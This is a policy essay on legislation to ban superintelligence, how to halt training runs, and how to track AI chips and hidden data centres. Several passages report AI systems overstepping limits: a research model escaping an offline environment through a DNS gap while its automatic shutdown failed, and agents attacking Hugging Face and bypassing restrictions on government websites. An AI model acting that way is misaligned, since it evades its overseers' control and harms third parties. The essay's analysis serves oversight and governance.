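All these definitions are hard to apply before a model exists, because nobody can predict its abilities precisely from the plan for the training run. Nobody can read them off the model's weights either, so developers have to test the model by giving it tasks. Testing partly trained versions along the way helps, but those models already exist too. Tests are also better at finding an ability than at ruling one out. A model that fails to break into a computer, for example, may only have needed better instructions or tools. The sponsors'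 summary allows for this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to show the forbidden capabilities.

Testing at the end is good enough for most products, but it may be too late for an AI model. A car that fails its crash test isn't sold and does no further harm. A finished model is a file that a thief may copy before testing is done, and if it meets the American bill's second definition, it could also plan and carry out the disempowerment of its testers.

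The drafters evidently considered that someone might build a superintelligence despite a ban. Sanders and Casar would have the new department supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". ControlAI's text would require courts to order the destruction of a convicted developer's weights. It would also require ministers to plan how the armed forces should respond if a superintelligence were built, and how the government should keep functioning. These precautions are reasonable, but they apply only after the ban has failed.

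### Forbidding the warning signs

To get earlier warning, both bills also restrict abilities that a model might show on the way to superintelligence. They call these abilities "precursors".

The American bill lists six precursor traits. Roll Call names three: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Del Schlangen names two more in a November 2026 article for the libertarian magazine Reason: the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they also promised to ban systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

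A system with any one of the six traits would be illegal. Schlangen reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the penalties include up to 20 years in prison in some cases. In their summary, the sponsors promise "the corporate death penalty" for companies.

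Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, citing the sponsors' September press release, in which they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automating research, without that qualifier.

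Schlangen adds that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI designs better AI, only once and doesn't define it. This matters because Casar had called for a ban on it on social media, and pointed to this bill when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

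The trait of deceiving humans seems even more vulnerable to this objection. Any chatbot that can write a convincing excuse for missing work has some capacity to deceive people. Unless the bill defines the trait more narrowly, it could ban nearly all AI systems. American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law if it is too vague for an ordinary person to know what it prohibits, so the government could lose its first prosecution because of loose wording.

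The sponsors' best answer would start by agreeing that the bill covers existing models. In their announcement, they said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged cases of their AI escaping human control and hacking into other companies' systems. Someone who believes this wouldn't object to the law applying to the models responsible. The sponsors could also point out that the ban doesn't depend on the phrase "recursive self-improvement", because the list separately describes the ability to automate AI research. They could add that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to alter a model and keep it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

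This is a good answer to the charge of muddle, but it is less convincing on how the companies would comply. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in, so a developer might be unable to remove the second ability without damaging the first. And if the law forbids possession, a company would be breaking it even while the department supervised repairs to its illegal model. So would anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the six traits. Congress could fix this with a transition period. It could also replace "greatly" with a measured amount and say what kind of deception it means. But if it wants to ban the abilities of today's leading models, it will also have to accept losing some very useful products.

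The British draft handles existing models differently. It regulates four skills: cyberattack, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and other resources, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. A model counts as having one of these skills only if it can use that skill with little or no real human direction. It would be an offence to set out to improve such a skill materially as a step towards superintelligence, but a model would not be illegal just for having one. Developers would also have to take precautions against improving these skills by accident, such as screening training data and not rewarding the model for using them.

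This would let people go on using today's models, but it would restrict the next generation. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase. If a developer makes a material improvement, the draft presumes that it ran a substantial risk of helping to create a superintelligence, and a court would convict if it had unreasonably ignored that risk. Almost any model that programs better than its predecessor will probably also be better at attacking computers. ControlAI anticipated this difficulty, and the draft requires ministers to regulate other abilities that might carry over into the four skills. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

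ControlAI's text is also much more specific about AI that improves AI. It forbids anyone to pursue "automated AI research and development", which it defines as enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of such research with "material autonomy". This research includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, producing training data, and designing chips. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

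That largely answers Schlangen's objection to the American bill, but it leaves a loophole. A company could let AI plan all of its research and have an employee press a button to approve each stage. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the four skills, but not in its definition of material autonomy, so the company could argue that its research was lawful. Adding a sentence with the same rule to that definition would close the loophole.

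### What a legislature could settle

A law banning "superintelligence" would need to define the word. In September 2026 Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. American officials may therefore end up using the same name for an ordinary chatbot and for what Sanders wants to ban. This would be confusing, but a statute can set its own definition, and judges would follow it.

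Jerry Kaplan objects that no clear test separates superintelligence from existing AI. He is right that nobody can say where the boundary lies, but legislators often regulate without knowing exactly where harm begins. For example, they set speed limits without knowing the speed at which a particular driver will lose control on a particular bend. They choose a number that drivers can read and the police can measure, and accept that it will slow down some people who would have been safe.

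A legislature needs only the will to write a clear limit into law now, such as a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with added rules about split runs and distillation. But the limit could be too high. If developers could reach superintelligence with 10^23 FLOP, this ban would not prevent it. Because scientists don't know how much computation superintelligence would require, legislators can protect against this error only by setting the limit well below the level that seems dangerous. Each reduction stops more harmless work, and even a low limit might not be strict enough.

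A legislature can settle less by itself with an ability rule. It can ban AI that can hack into computers without human direction, but somebody then has to design a test for that ability, and developers will have a strong incentive to train their models to pass it. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a model without the developer watching, and would forbid the developer from keeping detailed results. It would also make ministers review the reasoning behind their precautions at least every six months. These provisions would make cheating harder, but nobody can yet guarantee that a test will find every dangerous ability. More determined legislators could fund work on better tests, but that work might not succeed.

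A government could combine two kinds of rule, using the size of a planned training run to decide which developers need permission and tests of ability to decide what they may do with the finished model. The American bill goes some way towards this. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. A Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, reproduced on congress.wiki, relies on procedure alone. It would forbid the deployment of an advanced system unless the developer had met its duties under a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the company had released the model without meeting those duties, not that the model was a superintelligence. But a rule about release does not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally, so a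 ban on superintelligence would also need a limit that applies before training begins.

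## Halting known training runs at home

The easiest training runs to stop are the ones a government already knows about, on its own territory, at companies with offices and bank accounts there. The United States could almost certainly stop these runs. It is less certain that a president could stop them without Congress, or that the work would stay stopped for years.

### Who would receive the order

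Only a few American companies train frontier models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some own their data centres and others rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, so the government could order the developer, the cloud company or both to halt a training run.

The sites are hard to hide. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, says that Meta is building a Manhattan-sized data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI "at scale", and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks supplied with at least 20 kilowatts each. An inspector can check the power and cooling conditions without knowing anything about the models inside.

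Suppose that an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. A 20-megawatt site could then power

20,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 14,000 chips

At 40% of full speed, these chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 20 days and 3 × 10^26 in about 20 months. A site just below the power limit could therefore break the training limit in Sanders's September bill within three weeks, but would be a poor place to train a frontier model. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts.

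The March bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs and the effects of data centres. Companies could still train models at existing sites.

### From an order to a seizure

The mildest measure is to order the company to stop the run. A training run is a set of programs that the engineers in charge can cancel. The company would lose little work by obeying, because developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained weights, known as a checkpoint. But it could also easily reverse the halt by resuming from the latest checkpoint.

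A government can order a halt only to training runs it knows about. Under a licensing system, any run above a set size is illegal until the government approves it, so the company has to report it first. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of enforcement to taxation. Employers withhold tax before paying their workers, and the tax office pursues anyone who still owes. Similarly, licensing blocks unapproved runs in advance, while fines and chip seizures deal with violations that inspectors discover later.

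A government that licensed only the largest groups of chips would miss many that could exceed its limit on training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often set thresholds of 10^20 operations per second for a group of chips and 10^25 total operations for a training run. A group just below the first threshold could reach the second in little more than a day.

If a company ignored the order, the government could act through its suppliers. A cloud provider can lock out a customer within minutes. Stopping chip sales works much more slowly because the chips already installed keep running. To immediately stop a company that owns its data centre, the government would need access to the site.

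*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by the MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, rates how ready various methods of control are. The top rating, which means that no technological hurdles remain, goes to inspections, continuous monitoring and restrictions applied at the data centre, such as switching chips off or limiting the connections between them. The lowest rating goes to controls built into the chips. A government can therefore use existing methods at a known site if it can send people there, but it would have to wait for new technology to switch off chips remotely wherever they are.

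Cutting the electricity is cruder. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator have large new users disconnected during an emergency, so the equipment for doing this is ordinary. But data centres have backup generators, and some have their own gas turbines. A sudden cut could also take down the systems of hospitals, banks and other customers that share the building. A government would do better to give notice, let the data centre's operator move other customers' work elsewhere, and then cut off both the grid connection and the fuel supply.

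As a last resort, the government could seize the site. This would take some police officers and a few technicians who can shut down the machines safely. The chips are fragile, need constant cooling and cannot be moved overnight, so the owner could do little to resist except go to court.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI has shown that a developer can easily stop training. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

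The second pause came after a model escaped from an environment that was meant to be offline. On 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

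OpenAI, one of the world's leading developers, suspended training, evaluation and the use of its most capable models with tools. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company announced the pause on 25 September, about five days after it began if Radar Digital's count is correct.

In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards that includes a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it fails itself.

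The 35-second figure applies to inference in OpenAI's research, including the output that models produce during reinforcement learning. Stopping that output also cuts off the data that this training needs. In the first stage of training, a model learns from a fixed collection of data instead, so the figure may not apply, though engineers can still cancel the job. The figure also excludes the time taken to decide to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that, under procedures OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

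These delays hardly matter for a ban, since two and a half hours is about 0.1% of a 90-day training run. They matter much more if a model is already doing harm, and the September failure shows that a company may be slow to stop a model even when it wants to. A government that relied on developers to stop a superintelligence after it started misbehaving would need shutdowns to be far more reliable than one that stopped the training run months earlier.

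The pauses are also weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an order it opposed. OpenAI chose which work to stop and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A government would set its own conditions, which the company might find unreasonable. Engineers who had agreed to an 11-day pause for repairs might be much less helpful during a ban that threatened their jobs. In August, OpenAI had paused some work, but neither it nor Anthropic was stopping (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

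In some respects, though, a compelled halt would be easier than a voluntary one. Competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may violate antitrust law, and TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown had already helped trigger a lawsuit. Companies that stop because the law requires it have a good defence, and they don't have to worry that a domestic rival will overtake them during the pause.

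### What a president could do without Congress

No American statute was written to stop private companies from training AI, so a president acting alone would have to adapt powers meant for other purposes.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In October 2023, Joe Biden used its information-gathering powers to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, a requirement that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. A president might try to go further and halt a run by allocating its chips to defence work, and the Act protects companies from liability when they break a contract to obey such an order. But the Act was meant to increase supplies for national defence, and a court might well object to using it to keep chips idle. Congress also has to renew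 most of the Act periodically.

Emergency economic powers look broader, but they may not cover domestic training runs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. It applies to property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Foreign investors or customers might provide that interest for some AI companies, but the Act would be hard to apply to an American company training a model on its own chips in Ohio. The Act also exempts informational materials, which helped TikTok defeat Trump's 2020 order against it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets presidents "regulate" imports. Judges who read the Act that narrowly might also decide that it does not authorise a ban on computation.

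Export controls give the Commerce Department more practical leverage. They cover chips and technology leaving the country, and technology that a company shares with foreign employees inside the United States. Since AI companies employ many foreigners, a strict licensing rule could seriously disrupt their work. Companies also have less scope to challenge export controls than most other regulations, because Congress exempted the controls from much of the usual judicial review. But the June 2026 order to Anthropic dealt with finished models, not a training run. A company with American staff, chips and customers could in principle continue training without exporting anything.

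Two laws from the early Cold War show how far Congress can go in restricting a technology. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret if publication would endanger national security. It doesn't stop research, and it doesn't apply to an invention that a company never tries to patent. Atomic energy law is a closer model for a ban. In 1946, Congress made the government the sole owner of material for nuclear bombs, and since 1954 it has been illegal to build or run a reactor without a federal licence. These rules don't cover AI, but Congress could write similar ones for large training runs. Its power to regulate interstate commerce would almost certainly be enough.

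A determined president could probably use existing powers to disrupt a particular training run for weeks, especially if the company would rather cooperate than fight a government that is also its customer. A general halt lasting years would need a new statute. Even Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), asked only that the government be able to block a model's deployment, a power Congress would also have to create.

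### What the companies would argue in court

A company that wanted to keep training would probably ask a judge to suspend the order at once. The ruling on that request could matter more than the final one, because if the judge let a 90-day run continue during the case, the model might be finished before the government won.

The company's best argument against a president acting alone would be lack of authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorisation from Congress. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. Stopping an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars would surely be such a question. A statute that set a limit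 of, say, 10^24 operations would answer this objection. Congress could also let an agency adjust the limit, as long as it gave the agency a principle to follow.

Second, a developer could argue that the First Amendment protects choosing data and training a model to produce text, since a federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that it protects computer source code. But courts allow limits on conduct that also affect speech if the limits serve an important purpose and don't restrict much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied a similar test in January 2025 when it upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. A limit on FLOP should do fairly well under this test because it applies regardless of what text the model produces. A ban on publishing research would do much worse because judges are very suspicious of laws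 that stop people from publishing. The research restrictions in MIRI's treaty are therefore more vulnerable in American courts than its limits on training.

Companies would also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Seizing chips would clearly raise this issue. At the 2025 price of about $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, not counting the building or lost business. A company told only to stop training would have a weaker claim, since it could still use the chips for inference. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. A permanent ban would be riskier for the government, but a company that won on this point would usually get money, not permission to resume the run.

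### China's powers at home

China's published AI rules are also mostly about products. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for some services offered to the public, but exempt research and development that companies keep to themselves. The government has other ways to stop a run. Its 2015 national security law provides for reviews of key technologies, and the state controls the main electricity and telecommunications companies. The courts answer to the Communist Party, so a developer would have little hope of getting a judge to suspend an order the leadership wanted enforced.

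Beijing has also shut down profitable industries at short notice. In July 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects. A few weeks earlier, the authorities had cracked down on bitcoin mining, which uses large numbers of specialised chips to earn cryptocurrency, and officials in Sichuan had told power companies to cut off the mines. China's measured share of the world's mining fell from the largest of any country to about zero that summer. Many miners shipped their machines abroad, but within months around a fifth of the world's mining was apparently back in China, despite the ban.

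Frontier training would be harder to hide than bitcoin mining, because mining works well on small groups of machines in scattered buildings. But the bitcoin case shows that even a government with few legal constraints can close the known sites quickly and still have trouble preventing the activity from resuming. Local officials who have invested in data centres may be reluctant to report them.

### What could go wrong after the order

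A company might move its work abroad. It can send the weights over the internet in hours, but to continue training it needs a foreign site with tens of thousands of chips and enough electricity. The March bill in the U.S. Senate would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws. The ban would make a replacement site hard to build, but it would not reclaim chips already abroad or stop the weights from leaving. A government could also bar American companies from training through foreign subsidiaries. Signs of relocation would include new leases, large transfers of money and data, and increased electricity use at foreign data centres. Foreign developers who were never under American control are a separate problem.

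Employees might leave too. Researchers would keep their knowledge after an order stopped their company's chips, and another government could offer them chips and high salaries. Barnett and colleagues rate the tracking of key researchers as technologically ready, but concern for the researchers' liberty is a bigger obstacle than the technology. The United States could restrict what its citizens do for foreign developers, much as it barred Americans in October 2022 from helping to make advanced chips in China. Within days, American equipment suppliers withdrew staff from a leading Chinese chipmaker. China can go further and forbid people to leave the country. Group resignations and sudden gaps in researchers' publications would give some warning, though a few quiet departures might go unnoticed. Most researchers would probably rather have a legal job and publish their results, so the law would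 deter many of them even if the police could never catch them.

Companies would be more tempted to relabel training as other work, because nobody would have to move. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on tasks and then adjusting its weights, so a company could describe the first part as testing or customer service. Its electricity use would look much the same either way. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from all its weights, and check it again later. If the fingerprint had changed, someone had altered the weights. This would catch a company that kept training the model it had shown to the inspector, but not one that secretly trained a second copy. To find that copy, inspectors would have to account for what every chip on the site was doing.

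A company could also keep a checkpoint for later. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If a 90-day run were halted halfway, whoever had the checkpoint would need only 45 more days on the same hardware to finish it. The government could demand that the company hand over or delete every copy, but it could not prove that none remained. Often the first sign of a hidden copy would be a new model that appeared sooner than a fresh run would allow. So it is better to prevent a run from starting than to stop it halfway, and inspectors would have to keep watching the chips after a halt.

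All these checks require officials who understand what they are looking at. The March bill would let the Energy Department issue subpoenas and inspect data centres, but the quarterly reports it requires would cover matters such as water, noise, wages and finances, not what anyone was training. Governments already depend heavily on developers to report incidents. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June 2026, and TechSpot reports that the authorities were notified only in September.

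A proposal for federal regulation, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would place independent examiners inside AI companies, much as the Pentagon places staff in weapons factories. It would also give federal agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard. It argues that the government lacks only courage, since it has regulated dangerous technologies before. That is mostly fair, but examiners with the right skills are scarce, and the companies can pay them far more than a government normally does.

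Some of these people already work outside the companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. A government could hire or contract such evaluators and give them a legal right to enter without the company's invitation. It could begin with the few companies that matter most. But it would need to recruit and train the examiners before the halt, because an official who can't tell training from inference will have to rely on what the company says.

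## Finding the chips and checking what they are used for

Inspecting one data centre, however thoroughly, does not reveal a training run somewhere else, so to enforce a lasting halt, governments also have to track new chips from the factory, find the chips that companies have already sold, and check what the owners do with them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for doing this. (A GPU is the most common kind of AI chip.) They found that the proposals focus more on policing known sites than on finding hidden ones, although they expect finding hidden sites to become impossible first.

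### New chips

Making an AI chip takes several companies. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits. A factory, usually one of TSMC's, then prints them onto silicon with ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project very fine patterns of light. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten say no other company can match its scale and reliability.

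This concentration means inspectors would have only a few sites to watch. They could also check each company's figures against the others'. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so if the memory makers shipped five million stacks for H100s and the packaging plant reported 900,000 finished chips, the inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 100,000. Some would be faulty, but the plant would have to show them to the inspectors.

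After packaging, the chips go to server manufacturers, distributors and customers, and become harder to track. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose keeping a worldwide registry, recording everyone who handles each chip, and checking buyers. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends that the American government certify distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, and that each shipment carry a tag from the point of sale. None of these measures requires new technology. Barnett and colleagues rated shipment tracking as ready in 2025, whereas chips that securely report their own location did not yet have working prototypes.

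If tracking failed, governments could stop the production of advanced chips altogether. The factories that make them are huge, expensive and easily disrupted. Barnett and colleagues think states could already shut them down in a way that rivals could confirm, for example from satellite images and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today and for the next few years.

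The main exception is China, which has its own chip designers and factories. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably produced about a hundred times as many of them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Chhabra was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reason to stress the gap. But even if the gap is that wide, nobody could track Chinese-made chips without China's help. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could track most of the rest by themselves.

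### Chips already sold

Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold and distributed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used public information to match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

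A government may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified sites that hold only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. A government could do much better by requiring owners to declare their chips and comparing the declarations with the manufacturers' sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work, and they treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips is only 5% of the total, but ten times as many as a large training run needs.

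Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace on paper, because false documents or front companies can conceal the real buyer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers still brought an estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000, according to Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

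Later evidence suggests a larger total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power. Publicly alleged cases total nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have probably noticed only about a quarter of the smuggling. It based this detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud and allows for a range of 10% to 80%, so the total could be far off.

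The largest prosecution concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. The Justice Department accuses them of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed them on to China, though in the indictment it explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived. Most of the other diversion cases that Epoch AI lists are much smaller, ranging from six chips to about 10,000. Courts have not yet tested most allegations of this kind.

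Inspectors can also compare sales records with the chips found at a company's sites. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. An investigator would then know to question Megaspeed about the other 50,000, though the difference doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them.

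The United States has already tried to control chips and lost track of hundreds of thousands, as critics of a ban can fairly point out. But it was trying to keep them out of China, which wanted them. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, and journalists found dozens of dealers there who advertised openly. A treaty that China had joined would make these dealers criminals in their own country, though it would not create records of the chips they had already sold.

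### Why a large hidden cluster is hard to hide

Suppose that someone gathered all the chips in the CNAS estimate at one site to do a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, somewhat larger than the frontier run described earlier. If all 140,000 were H100s performing 10^15 useful operations per second, they would finish in about 41 days. But the estimate includes older and slower chips, and Epoch AI puts their combined power at about 103,000 H100s. The run would then take

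5 × 10^26 ÷ (103,000 × 10^15) ≈ 4.9 × 10^6 seconds, or about 56 days.

At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take about 140 days. The site would draw between 140 and 200 megawatts, depending on the mix of chips, which is at least as much as 115,000 American homes. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with the equivalent of about 199,000 H100s and computing equipment that can use 237 megawatts. Epoch AI worked out these figures without going inside, from satellite images, regulatory filings and what it knows about chips and cooling.

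Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large sites are conspicuous mainly because they have to get rid of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how smaller sites are harder to recognise. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling plant usually found on much larger buildings, which makes the site look odd from above. A thousand can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

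The next table combines these descriptions with the time each group of chips would need to finish the large run or to reach the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty. It assumes that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| H100s at one site | Power | Time to 5 × 10^26 | Time to 10^24 | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
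| 100,000 | 140 MW | 58 days | 2.8 hours | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 19 months | 28 hours | Too much cooling for the building |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 16 years | 12 days | Chillers like a hospital's |
| 100 | 140 kW | 160 years | 4 months | Nothing unusual |

Anyone planning a secret training run has to choose between speed and concealment. Gathering the chips in one place makes the run fast but easy to notice. At a site small enough to escape notice, a frontier run takes many years, during which the chips age and the people involved have time to talk. Developers can try to spread the run over many small sites, but they then need more buildings, technicians and people who can keep a secret.

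The last two columns are less encouraging for MIRI. Satellite images could help enforce a ban on runs of 5 × 10^26 operations, but not one on runs of 10^24, because an ordinary-looking container of chips could complete one in four months. To enforce the lower limit, governments would have to rely on sales records, electricity data and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a state actively hiding a site might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. Their figure of 10,000 for sites that nobody is hiding rests on one open analysis of a small sample, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

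### The chance of getting caught

Electricity records can reveal sites that look ordinary from above. MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even this many draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling. That is as much as 20 American homes use on average. The chips would also run day and night, while most businesses use much less electricity when they are closed.

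Utilities already find secret loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. To find the theft, the utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters. It eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

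Someone who paid for the electricity could still hide the chips inside a factory or office that used much more. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 H100s in this way, too many to search quickly. But an inspector needs to find only one hidden site to expose a whole network. If a network uses n of these sites and inspectors visit m different ones at random, the chance that they miss every hidden site is approximately

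(1 − m/235,000)^n

A run of 10^26 operations would need about 131 hidden sites to finish within two years. Inspectors would have to make about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so this is quite feasible.

Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. Parshall finds that a run of 10^25 operations needs only 13, which raises the number of visits needed to about 24,000 a year. Two sites could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about a year, and by the same formula, catching them would take about 91,000 visits a year. Random inspections would therefore work well against a secret frontier run but poorly against a small breach of the treaty. The odds of detection would be higher if employees gave tips and lower if inspectors failed to recognise hidden chips.

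How high the chance of detection has to be depends on what the cheat hopes to gain. In Parshall's simple model, cheating is worthwhile only if

chance of getting caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a chance of being caught just above 50% is enough to deter a rational person. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance has to exceed 90%. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring enormous wealth or military supremacy might accept a very high risk of a fine or a prison sentence. This calculation also ignores timing. If a government discovers a training run after two years, the model's weights may already exist.

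These figures are for the United States and assume that inspectors can trust the meters and enter the buildings. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. The figures are of little use for assessing a foreign government's secret project, because that government would control the meters, the utility and the police.

### Training or inference?

If people may keep using existing models, a government that finds a data centre must also check whether it is training new ones. In training, thousands of chips usually work in step, stop to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Power use is less regular during inference, when models respond to users, because requests arrive at different times. Parshall reports that Kimpson and colleagues used this difference in October 2026 to tell training from inference at a data centre's electricity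 meter.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard such methods as useful but too crude to be conclusive. The methods might show that a site is training something, but not whether the model is a permitted weather forecaster or a forbidden chatbot. Reinforcement learning also blurs the difference. An operator who knows what the inspectors are measuring could try to disguise the site's activity.

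Baker and colleagues therefore propose six separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect any large violation by itself. A state would have to evade all six to cheat without being caught. Most of the researchers work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the American government.

| Layer | How it would work | Ready in 2025? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
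| Security features in AI chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of its work | No | Flaws that owners could exploit and nobody could repair |
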